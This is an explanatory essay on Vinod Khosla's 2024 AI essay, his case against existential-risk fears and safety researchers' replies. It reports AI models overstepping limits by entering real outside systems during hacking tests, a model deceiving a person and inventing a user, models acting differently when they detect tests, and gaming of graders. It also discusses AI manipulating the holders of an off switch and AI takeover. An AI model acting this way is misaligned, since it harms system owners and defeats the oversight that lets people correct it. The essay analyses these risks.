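# Vinod Khosla's 2024 essay "AI: Dystopia or Utopia?" and its view of existential risk

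## The essay, its author and its argument in outline

*AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* is an essay by Vinod Khosla, an Indian-born investor in California and an early backer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He published it in September 2024 on the website of his firm, Khosla Ventures. He argues that most fears about artificial intelligence are unfounded, and that Western countries should worry far more about losing an AI race to China than about AI escaping human control. He also argues that AI could make goods, services and expert advice abundant within about 25 years. He wrote the essay partly against people he calls "doomers", who think that advanced AI might wipe out humanity.

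### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even if everyone survived it. Journalists usually use the term to mean only extinction. Brown (2026) reports warnings from people in the industry that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Brumfiel (2026) describes a surge of such fears in September 2026, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*.

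One way such a catastrophe could happen is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. A program that copied itself to other computers to escape a shutdown would be out of control whether or not it was conscious. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

Khosla mostly writes about "sentient AI", meaning an independent and malevolent AI that turns on people. This risk is narrower than loss of control because it also requires consciousness and ill will.

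### The author and his stake

Khosla came to the United States in 1976 from a home in India that had never had a television or telephone, as he recalls in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). In 1982 he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He later joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, where he helped build Juniper Networks, an internet equipment maker that returned about 2,500 times the money invested. He has run Khosla Ventures since 2004, according to the business podcast Masters of Scale.

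In 2019 Khosla bought 5 per cent of OpenAI for 50 million dollars and became its first venture capital investor, according to Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla's AI Vision* (2025). Business Insider's *OpenAI backer Vinod Khosla on why all the executive departures may be* (2024) more precisely describes Khosla Ventures as the first investor after OpenAI changed its corporate structure. The investment looked odd enough at the time that Khosla sent his own investors a letter of apology.

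He therefore stands to gain if governments take his advice and let AI companies build quickly. Besides OpenAI, Khosla Ventures lists Commonwealth Fusion Systems among its companies, and Khosla counts on fusion to power the future he describes. In the essay's introduction he recalls backing Netscape, Juniper, Amazon and Google but does not mention OpenAI, whose safety work he later cites as a reason for confidence. The Information disclosed the OpenAI holding when it published his later article *Refounding America*. All this is a good reason to check his claims, though it does not refute them.

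### Date and versions

The essay's page shows no date, but the essay was online by 24 September 2024, when Royle (2024) quoted it at length in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*. Two days earlier, TIME had published an interview with Khosla about AI and its regulation, Rajvanshi's *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI* (2024).

The essay exists in two full texts, one of roughly 10,000 words and one of 13,150, which Khosla Ventures now presents as the full version alongside a 3,150-word summary. Royle's quotations show that the shorter full text came first. She quotes Khosla's estimate that AI can do "80% of 80% of all jobs, maybe more", with no date attached, and those words appear only in that text. In the longer one he writes "possibly" instead of "maybe more" and allows 25 years. He must have expanded the essay within weeks, because an article in Worth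 magazine, written just after the US election of November 2024, already describes the 13,150-word text and the summary.

Much of the new material is economic. Khosla added a timetable, a passage comparing the coming economy to the one in *Star Trek*, and a more cautious discussion of how demand for doctors or accountants would respond to lower prices. He also moved a passage comparing the power of technology executives with that of Xi Jinping. It used to close the economics chapter and now directly follows the warnings about China.

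### The argument in order

Khosla begins with the steam engine because he thinks AI does for thinking what engines did for muscle. Before engines, people relied on their own muscles and those of animals, fuelled by food and helped by levers and pulleys. Engines let them use energy from coal and oil instead. He calls AI different in kind from the microprocessor, the internet and the mobile phone because those gave the brain better tools, whereas AI supplies brainpower from outside the brain.

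After earlier inventions, workers who lost one trade could often learn another. If a machine can supply the skill itself, as Khosla assumes, retraining may not help displaced workers. He accepts this and does not expect new jobs to replace old ones in the long run. The same premise explains why he cares so much about who gets the technology first.

Khosla next addresses the harms people fear from AI. For job loss and inequality he proposes redistribution, perhaps through a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone. He says legislation can limit surveillance. Against propaganda and manipulation he expects many competing AIs, including a personal one that protects each consumer, and he finds a single AI overlord far-fetched. He writes that biased decisions in medicine and the courts originate with people, and that AI can expose and correct them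 while humans keep the power to withdraw its authority. On creativity, he says he used AI to make a song for his daughter's wedding despite having "zero musical talent". He adds that people who dislike these changes can live without AI, as the Amish live without much modern technology.

Khosla generally answers that these outcomes are for society to choose. He argues that capitalism exists "by permission of democracy", so voters can change its rules. This reassurance depends on the governments that would have to act, as Khosla partly concedes. He writes that in a democracy that "drifts without strong policy", a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces instability.

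Khosla addresses extinction last among the fears about AI. He offers several separate arguments against it, including progress in alignment research and the unlikelihood that many different AIs would all turn on humanity at once. His most forceful claim is that falling behind China is the larger danger, because the country that leads in AI will gain economic power, then political influence, and will spread its values with both. He sees a "forced choice" between sitting still and charging ahead. Khosla wants governments to spend much more on safety research and to require off switches once researchers have tested them, but not to slow development by regulation. He regards treaties as pointless because nobody could verify how a country uses AI.

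Khosla trusts legislatures to rebuild the tax system and support people who no longer have jobs, but not to regulate AI development. These positions are consistent if the race is real, because delaying development would then do harm that redistribution would not. His case against early regulation therefore depends heavily on the race.

The last step in Khosla's argument is abundance. He foresees nearly free doctors and tutors for everyone, a billion two-legged robots in 25 years, and a three-day working week along the way. The comforts that about 700 million people enjoy today could reach all eight billion. He thinks AI is "necessary, but it is not sufficient" for this, and that policy is also needed.

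In the expanded text he gives the change three horizons, here counted from 2024:

- for the next five years, to about 2029, life may not feel dramatically different;
- between 10 and 20 years out, roughly 2034 to 2044, the transformation of society accelerates;
- utopia, which he defines as an abundance of goods, services and freedoms together with "a creative explosion", lies perhaps 25 years ahead, around 2049.

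Khosla does not describe the period from five to ten years out. Elsewhere in the essay he divides the future at 10, 25 and 50 years, and warns that the 10-to-25-year transition "could be very messy". He admits that the pace is hard to predict, so the dates are loose. 2026 falls in the period for which he forecast few effects that people would feel, so a quiet 2026 would not contradict his forecast.

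### How large he thinks the risk is

In December 2015, nine years before the essay, a Quora user asked Khosla about Elon Musk's remark that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat". His reply appears in *Top VC Says Gene Editing Is Riskier Than Artificial Intelligence* (Higginbotham, 2015). He called Musk's concern valid but "probably more manageable" than Musk suggested, and named the gene-editing technique CRISPR as a scarier technology already in use. He compared AI to nuclear science, which can produce bombs or clean energy depending on how people manage it. He did not know whether computers could take over in 20, 30 or 50 years, but thought it unlikely within five.

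By December 2023 Khosla was much blunter. OpenAI's board had recently dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned to the job, and Khosla accused "misinformed" board members of "applying the wrong religion". *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023), an article in Fortune, covers his remarks at a conference. He said the danger from sentient AI was "sort of not worthy of a conversation". He accepted that such an AI might kill everyone, but thought this about as likely as an asteroid destroying humanity, and he considered the risk from China "orders of magnitude" higher.

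Nine months later he gave the subject several pages. In the passage on existential risk, he calls a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" probably "the most significant threat AI poses" and says people must take it seriously. He says much the same of a "hard take-off", in which AI improves so fast that humans lose control of it. Yet he opens the same chapter by criticizing doomers for their attention to "the small 'bad sentient AI' risk", and near its end he again groups that risk with asteroids and pandemics.

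The two claims may be compatible, since a danger can be unlikely and still be the worst on the list. Khosla may also mean that rogue AI is the greatest threat from AI itself, while hostile governments that use AI are the greater threat overall. Either reading would fit his complaint that the doomers get their "risk/reward arithmetic" wrong. But he gives no probability for either danger. Without one, calling a risk "small" settles very little, because a small chance of losing everyone can outweigh a much larger chance of a loss from which people could recover.

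Khosla played the risk down further when he revised the essay. He cut a warning from Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, that AI could surpass human intelligence in general within a decade. He added a line saying that a slowdown may be "the greatest risk we could possibly take", and a question asking whether people should worry about the "remote possibility" of sentient AI killing six million people or about the certainty of six million children dying every year. He puts AI's possible death toll at six million, although the fear he is answering is that AI would kill everyone.

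The 3,150-word summary is even more dismissive than the full essay. In it, Khosla writes that "the real risk isn't 'sentient AI'" but losing the race, and he omits the sentence about the most significant threat. He keeps the call for heavy investment in safety research. To someone who read only the summary, Khosla would seem more confident than he does in the full essay.

### Later uses of the essay

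In May 2025 Khosla (2025) turned the essay into a set of slides under the same title. On one slide he asked whether sentient AI, listed with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear dangers, is the greatest risk humans face, and on the next he answered that "china is the biggest risk". He went a little further on safety than before, proposing to "overfund" it without stopping progress. He changed his dates more. Eight months earlier he had allowed 25 years, but he now expected AI to be capable of 80 per cent of 80 per cent of non-manual work before 2030, and of the same share of manual jobs around 2030.

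He kept to the shorter timetable in the March 2026 interview with Fortune, where he predicted that life would change as much by 2040 as it had since the 1970s, "if government policy allows it." That month Munis (2026), in *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*, also reported his view that "fear of AI" had American politics in a chokehold. Khosla Ventures introduces his summit talk on the same theme with the warning that AI could lead to dystopia "without proper safeguards".

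In July 2026, Khosla replied on X to Musk's prediction that money would not matter by 2036 because AI and robots would make more than anyone could consume. Khosla wrote that this would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and linked to the 2024 essay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reads the post as a warning that the technology may deliver while the political system keeps the gains from most people. *Refounding America*, in which Khosla calls for a new "basic economic contract", supports that reading. But "permits" could equally mean that frightened voters might block the technology, which is closer to what he had said in March. The 2024 essay is consistent with either reading, since Khosla writes there that income disparity will depend on whether elected officials are willing to redistribute, and also lists politicians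 who exploit public fears among the obstacles to utopia.

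## Khosla's case against AI doom and the safety researchers' replies

Khosla makes six arguments against the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, spread across the essay's passages on human agency, existential risk and health care. Yoshua Bengio answered several of them in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024), but he published it in July 2024, two months before the essay, and was replying to others who held the same views. Geoffrey Hinton, who with Bengio pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed the same questions in November 2026 at an annual public lecture series in Toronto named after Hinton.

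### An AI clever enough to be dangerous will follow directions

Khosla writes that AI is either "powerful enough to understand and follow our direction" or it is not, and that critics "can't have it both ways". This argument works well against one old worry, that a powerful machine might take an order too literally and do something terrible by mistake, because current language models usually interpret instructions as people mean them.

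But Khosla conflates understanding an instruction with being disposed to follow it. A burglar can understand the law and still break it. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton called this "the central difficulty" and said that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want." Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a version of the same point, holding that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Bengio's list of mistaken arguments includes the belief that very capable AI would be benevolent by nature.

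The danger doesn't require sentience either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Khosla cites, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without feelings or ill will. Almost any goal gives a capable system similar reasons to keep running and to gain access to money or computers.

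In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had entered real outside computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can have both problems even if it understands its instructions perfectly.

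Khosla could fairly answer that the models were misinformed. In the four cases that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers, the test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic still judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four.

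That defence is weaker for a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Christiano told the Toronto audience that the model tried to deceive a person who was obstructing it and invented another user to support its story. All these models were running without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's public products, so the incidents show what the models were inclined to do more than what customers would encounter.

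### People can revoke its powers

Khosla counts on people keeping the power to withdraw AI's authority, and he wants governments to require tested off switches to help them do so.

Christiano replies that a sufficiently capable AI would manipulate the people who control the off switch. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he describes an AI that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary citizen might not be able to tell whether the problem was AI or a government or company abusing it. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

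No system has done anything like this, and the scenario assumes abilities well beyond those of the models in the 2026 incidents. But a less dramatic problem has already occurred. An off switch helps only if somebody knows to use it, and in one of Anthropic's four incidents, nobody at the company did. An early version of one Claude model entered a real system in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find out until August, after an earlier search had missed the incident.

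Testing the switch is also harder than Khosla's proposal suggests. Christiano said that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. A model that accepts shutdown in the laboratory might therefore not accept it elsewhere.

Khosla doesn't discuss how his own forecast would make AI's powers harder to revoke. If AI comes to do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs, revoking its powers would mean closing hospitals and halting deliveries. People would still have the legal right to do so, but the disruption would be so severe that they might tolerate a great deal of harm from AI first.

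### Research is solving the control problem

Khosla thinks that safety research is making AI "more transparent and controllable", and he offers as evidence two lines of research and two researchers.

One line of work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This made chatbots far more helpful and polite. Its weakness is that the ratings measure what people like, so an answer with a flaw that raters can't spot scores as well as one without it. Raters will miss more flaws as models do work that fewer people can check. Christiano helped to invent RLHF while at OpenAI, and in Toronto he and Hinton described it as a temporary "band-aid".

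The other line is interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Khosla expected it to dispel the "scare-mongering" about black boxes within a decade. Two years later, the leading teams have lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how a model works, by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that it now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

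Developers have relied on an easier way of checking models, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This method is getting worse, which partly explains the change. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newest large model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

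Some interpretability methods do work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into ordinary English. One part of the tool writes a description of the numbers, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both parts for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry real information.

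Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. This bears directly on Christiano's worry about evaluations. However, training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. Anthropic's team uses such tools for monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

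Khosla cites Russell for the view that careful planning can keep AI under control. He correctly describes Russell's proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they keep seeking approval. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell and three co-authors worked out why this uncertainty could make a machine accept an off switch. Suppose, for example, that a machine is considering an action with a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10.

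- If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, and the owner always knows which case holds, the owner permits only the good action. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

A machine that cares only about its owner's good therefore prefers to leave the owner in charge. This preference disappears if the machine is certain what is good for the owner, because it then has nothing to learn by asking. The preference also weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10*e*, and once *e* passes 0.4 the machine does better by ignoring the owner. Hinton compares people supervising a far more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". An AI might well conclude that such a supervisor is wrong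 too often to be worth consulting.

Khosla reports Russell's proposal fairly but takes too much comfort from it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the usual way of building AI, which gives a machine a fixed objective, is a mistake and that researchers need to replace it. He is optimistic about machines built on the new plan. He also signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, a policy of the kind Khosla opposes. Khosla concedes that safety on Russell's plan "is not automatic or guaranteed".

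Christiano's views fit Khosla's case less well. When Khosla wrote, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Khosla cites him as saying that alignment problems are real but "not unsolvable". But in a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He now speaks of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and puts it at about 50 per cent if development continues as fast as possible. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year alone looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

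These are one expert's judgements, and the numbers don't come from experiments. But Christiano knows the methods Khosla relies on as well as anyone, and he recently joined the board of the foundation attached to OpenAI, the company Khosla backed. By Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better grading of models will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He has not declared the problem unsolvable, and he hopes that AI systems will themselves find the solution while they are rapidly improving. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says "we still don't know" how to make sure that powerful AIs will not turn against people.

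Khosla's research policy is closer to the safety researchers' than his tone suggests. He wants more government money for safety and "a substantial portion of university research" devoted to it. They disagree about what companies should do in the meantime. Khosla would keep building at full speed, while Christiano would stop training bigger and smarter models ("not training GPT-7," as he puts it) until developers have better safeguards and a reliable way to slow down.

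### Current systems lack autonomy

Khosla's fourth argument draws on Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Khosla, LeCun holds that current systems lack the basic mechanisms for self-awareness or autonomy, cannot set their own objectives, and depend entirely on people for them. Khosla adds that AI is a tool people can design and guide, whereas nuclear weapons and pandemics are plainly destructive from the start. Bengio describes LeCun as a friend with whom he has debated these questions many times, so leading researchers in the field disagree about them.

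In the 2026 tests that went wrong, people had set the goal, which was to complete a hacking exercise. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a model developed goals of its own, and on that one point the incidents support LeCun.

However, the models did choose the means, which caused the harm. An AI that pursues a human's goal through steps that no human approved is autonomous in the sense that matters for loss of control. The owner of a system it has entered has little reason to care whether it could also invent a final goal or feel anything. Khosla also uses LeCun's observation about the systems of 2024 to dismiss a fear about later ones. Bengio takes autonomy seriously enough to propose that researchers begin with AI that is not an agent.

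Anthropic first searched for such behaviour in roughly 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. After a fourth turned up elsewhere, it widened the search to about 481 million records. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

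This supports Khosla's case, since serious cases were rare, all four came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and better containment could have prevented them. But four in 481 million understates how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because in most of those records it had no route to a real outside system. Three in 141,000, or about one in 47,000, is a better guide, though even there many of the models may have had no real opportunity to misbehave. Both figures are also accurate only if the searches caught every case, and the first search missed some.

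### Many AIs will not all turn on humanity at once

Khosla expects many competing AIs and thinks they are unlikely to turn on people together "even in a worst-case scenario". He also wants Western AI to be strong enough to fight its "malicious counterparts".

The argument is powerful if the AIs fail independently. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10 per cent chance of turning on people. The chance that all ten do so is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that they share a flaw that would turn them all on people, the chance that all ten do so is 10 per cent, and the number of AIs gives no protection.

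Real systems lie somewhere between these cases, arguably closer to the shared flaw than Khosla places them. A popular model runs as a huge number of identical copies. Rival companies train on similar data and use similar methods, including rewards for high scores, which Christiano blames for teaching models to game their grading. The incidents of 2026 involved several versions of Claude. Anthropic blamed two alignment problems, both of which it had already described in reports on earlier models, so the same faults had persisted through at least one change of model.

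A takeover could also succeed without every AI joining in, if enough of them, or a single very capable one, took part while the others did nothing or obeyed human owners whom the hostile AI had fooled.

Some evidence supports Khosla's picture of AIs checking one another. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million records for Anthropic, a job too large for human readers, and found all four cases of misconduct by related models. Another company's model would have provided a stronger check, since a model may share the blind spots of its own family. Developers and regulators would have to arrange that kind of independence, because a market with many products doesn't guarantee it.

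### A remote risk against certain benefits

In his last argument, Khosla compares hostile AI with six million child deaths a year. He takes the number from a finding that he says appeared in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, twenty years before the essay. The finding was that better primary care could prevent 63 per cent of child deaths in 42 countries, or six million a year. Those countries accounted for 90 per cent of the world's child deaths.

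Khosla's figure for preventable child deaths is out of date. It implies about 9.5 million child deaths a year in those countries and 10.6 million worldwide. The United Nations estimated that 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, which is fewer deaths from all causes than Khosla counts as preventable. If the old percentages still held, better primary care could still save about 2.7 million children a year.

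Even with Khosla's figure, the comparison doesn't favour him as clearly as he thinks. Six million people are 0.075 per cent of the world's eight billion. If slowing AI by a year caused six million deaths but also cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.075 percentage points, it would save as many lives on average as it lost. With 2.7 million deaths, the break-even point falls to about 0.034 points.

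The calculation counts only people now alive and treats every life as equal. It assumes that AI would have prevented all those deaths during the year of delay and that nothing else would have. This favors Khosla's argument, since free medical advice does not supply vaccines or clean water. But AI might also save adults. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and if a year's delay caused all of those deaths, the break-even point would rise to 0.75 points. Counting future generations would make it much lower, because extinction would prevent them from living.

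Whether a year's delay is worth it then depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the delay would remove. In 2023 Khosla thought death by AI was about as likely as death by asteroid. On that view the whole risk is far smaller than 0.075 per cent, and no delay could be worth six million lives. Christiano's 10 per cent for the coming year is the chance of a takeover, which he thinks people might survive. If only one takeover in ten killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be 1 per cent, and a delay would need to remove about a thirteenth of it to break even. Nobody has shown that a year would do this. That would depend on whether researchers used the time well, and on whether the risk fell or merely arrived a year later.

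In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests that people who don't know whom to believe average over a range of probabilities, taken for instance from a poll of experts. If nine experts in ten put the risk at zero and the tenth puts it at 10 per cent, the average is 1 per cent, more than thirteen times Khosla's break-even figure. A sceptic could object that this lets a few pessimists decide the answer. Bengio also rejects the charge that such reasoning is a Pascal's wager, in which a vast stake makes even a negligible probability seem decisive. He is right if one uses Christiano's numbers, because 10 per cent is not negligible.

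The calculation leaves out the chance that a slowdown in the West would give China the lead, a risk Khosla considers larger than all the others.

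## Is losing an AI race to China the greater danger?

Khosla thinks slowing down would be the worst mistake the West could make. In the full essay on the Khosla Ventures website, he gets there in five steps:

1. The country that leads in AI over the next two decades will gain the most economic power, because AI will be the most valuable technology anyone can sell or give away.
2. Economic power brings political influence, especially in regions such as Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America.
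3. Influence brings a say over values, so the winner will "likely anoint the world's political system".
4. Regulation would slow the West while China carried on.
5. A treaty would not help, because nobody can verify how a country uses AI.

Khosla concludes that leading in technology is "an existential priority worthy of wartime mobilization". He used similarly strong language in March 2026, when he told a Fortune podcast that America was in "a techno-economic war with China" (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*). He dislikes most of Donald Trump's policies but "mostly" agrees with him on AI.

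Chinese dominance would have to be permanent to count as an existential risk. Khosla does not argue that it would be, and he takes seriously the view that China will peak within a decade.

### Comparing the two risks

Khosla compares the sizes of two risks, but a government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know how much slowing would change each one. Slowing is worthwhile if it lowers the expected harm from losing control of AI (its probability times its severity) by more than it raises the expected harm from China leading.

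In an invented example, losing control of AI does 100 units of harm and a Chinese lead does 50. A slowdown cuts the chance of losing control from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, but its effect on China's chance of taking the lead depends on whether China slows down too.

| | Full speed | Slowdown that China largely matches | Slowdown that China ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control | 10% | 6% | 6% |
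| Chance that China leads | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| Expected cost of losing control | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected cost of a Chinese lead | 20 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Total expected cost | 30 | 28.5 | 33.5 |

At full speed, losing the race to China is twice as large a risk as losing control of AI. Slowing down is still worthwhile if China largely does the same, but not if China carries on regardless. The break-even point is where slowing down raises China's chances of winning by 8 percentage points.

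The sizes of the two risks still matter in one way, because slowing down can't remove more danger than there is. In 2023 Khosla called the risk from China "orders of magnitude" higher. Suppose the risk of losing control were a hundredth of the risk from China, or 0.2 units in this example. Removing it completely would then justify a rise of no more than 0.4 points in China's chances, and in that case Khosla would be right to refuse almost any slowdown. But he gives no probabilities to support that ratio. Under Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, losing control would be the slightly larger risk in this example, at 22 units against 20.

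The example also treats the two dangers as separate, although a Chinese laboratory could lose control of its AI too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this is likely. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". If he is right, the table understates the danger of letting China lead. But American companies had incidents of their own in 2026, so the contrast is less sharp than he suggests.

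### What the leader would gain

Bauschard, a blogger responding to Amodei rather than Khosla, asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another uses more AI in its factories, schools and hospitals. An advantage in models might also disappear with the next release.

This matters for Khosla's first two steps, because he expects influence to come from things like free AI doctors and tutors. A poor country choosing an AI doctor may want the cheapest one that is good enough. Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, and Gordon reports that many are open for anyone to use and have gained customers worldwide. Airbnb, an American company, runs its customer-service chatbot on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. China could therefore win much of the influence Khosla worries about even if America keeps its technical lead.

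*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, another reply to Amodei, disputes the step from influence to values. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people and doesn't show that the state threatens others. Khosla could answer that he fears influence more than invasion. He says China's telecommunications networks let it watch people in more than 100 countries, and he asks readers to imagine "Xi's bots" privately persuading Western voters.

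In December 2023 Khosla thought it 95 per cent likely that Chinese bots would be influential in the 2024 American election. In October 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, judged that China was interfering in some races for Congress but not trying to sway the presidential race. That month Microsoft's analysts described Chinese accounts that attacked several Republican politicians, often drawing little attention. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the presidential result, but cautioned that data on voters' behaviour were limited.

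"Influential" is vague enough that Khosla could still defend the forecast, but on this evidence it failed. His essay, published six weeks before the vote, named only Russia as already interfering. Winning the AI race also would not stop bots of this kind, since a model some way behind the best can still write persuasive messages.

### Racing and control

A country gains nothing from winning the race if it can't control what it has built. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Khosla's essay has a similar gap, because his plan to build Western AI strong enough to fight hostile AI works only if the West can control it.

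Racing may also make loss of control more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, because a team that hates the thought of its rival winning will accept more risk to finish first. Talk of a "techno-economic war" would increase that enmity. The model is based on the assumption that the first powerful AI decides the outcome, which many believers in the race share. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges a related assumption, that the next two years will decide the contest.

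Khosla's point about a declining China also supports more than one policy. Political scientists use the term "Thucydides trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Khosla fears the opposite, a China that grows more desperate as it weakens, and Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue for that view at length in *Danger Zone* (2022). But a desperate government has the most reason to act when its rival is about to gain a permanent lead. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people. A decisive American lead could therefore provoke the aggression that Khosla wants it to prevent.

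### Could anyone check an agreement?

Khosla dismisses treaties because AI use is hidden, whereas the use of nuclear or biological weapons is obvious. He is largely right that AI use is hidden, since no inspector could read everything that a country's AI systems write.

However, arms control doesn't usually depend on catching a weapon in use. Nuclear agreements limit what countries build and test, and inspectors count missiles and visit enrichment plants. Most proposals for AI similarly focus on training the most powerful models, which takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity.

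In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check that a country is following rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Because the methods are largely independent, a country that cheated would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues report that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

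A cruder rule might be easier to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that America and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Inspectors could check this limit without reading any code. But the limit would not cover training in existing data centres, and as methods improve, developers can train more capable models with the same electricity.

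A country could also get around a treaty by hiding a cluster of chips, or by copying abilities from a rival's model by training on its answers, a technique called distillation that needs far less computing power. Even supporters of a strict treaty admit that inspectors might steal secrets and that America would give up its lead.

Khosla's view has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. This is a good argument against a treaty nobody can verify, but a weaker one against research into verifying future treaties, which costs little and doesn't slow anyone down.

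Some people in the industry now want that research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to work with other countries to build the capacity to "pace" AI that automates AI research. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends preparing verification measures through official talks with China. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such measures could let both countries slow down without having to trust each other.

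Detecting a violation of an agreement to slow down doesn't stop the violation. Amodei made this point in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), writing that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. One reader replied online that the difficulty of cooperation may be as hard to predict as the difficulty of alignment. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

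### The calls to slow down in 2026

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown anyway in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

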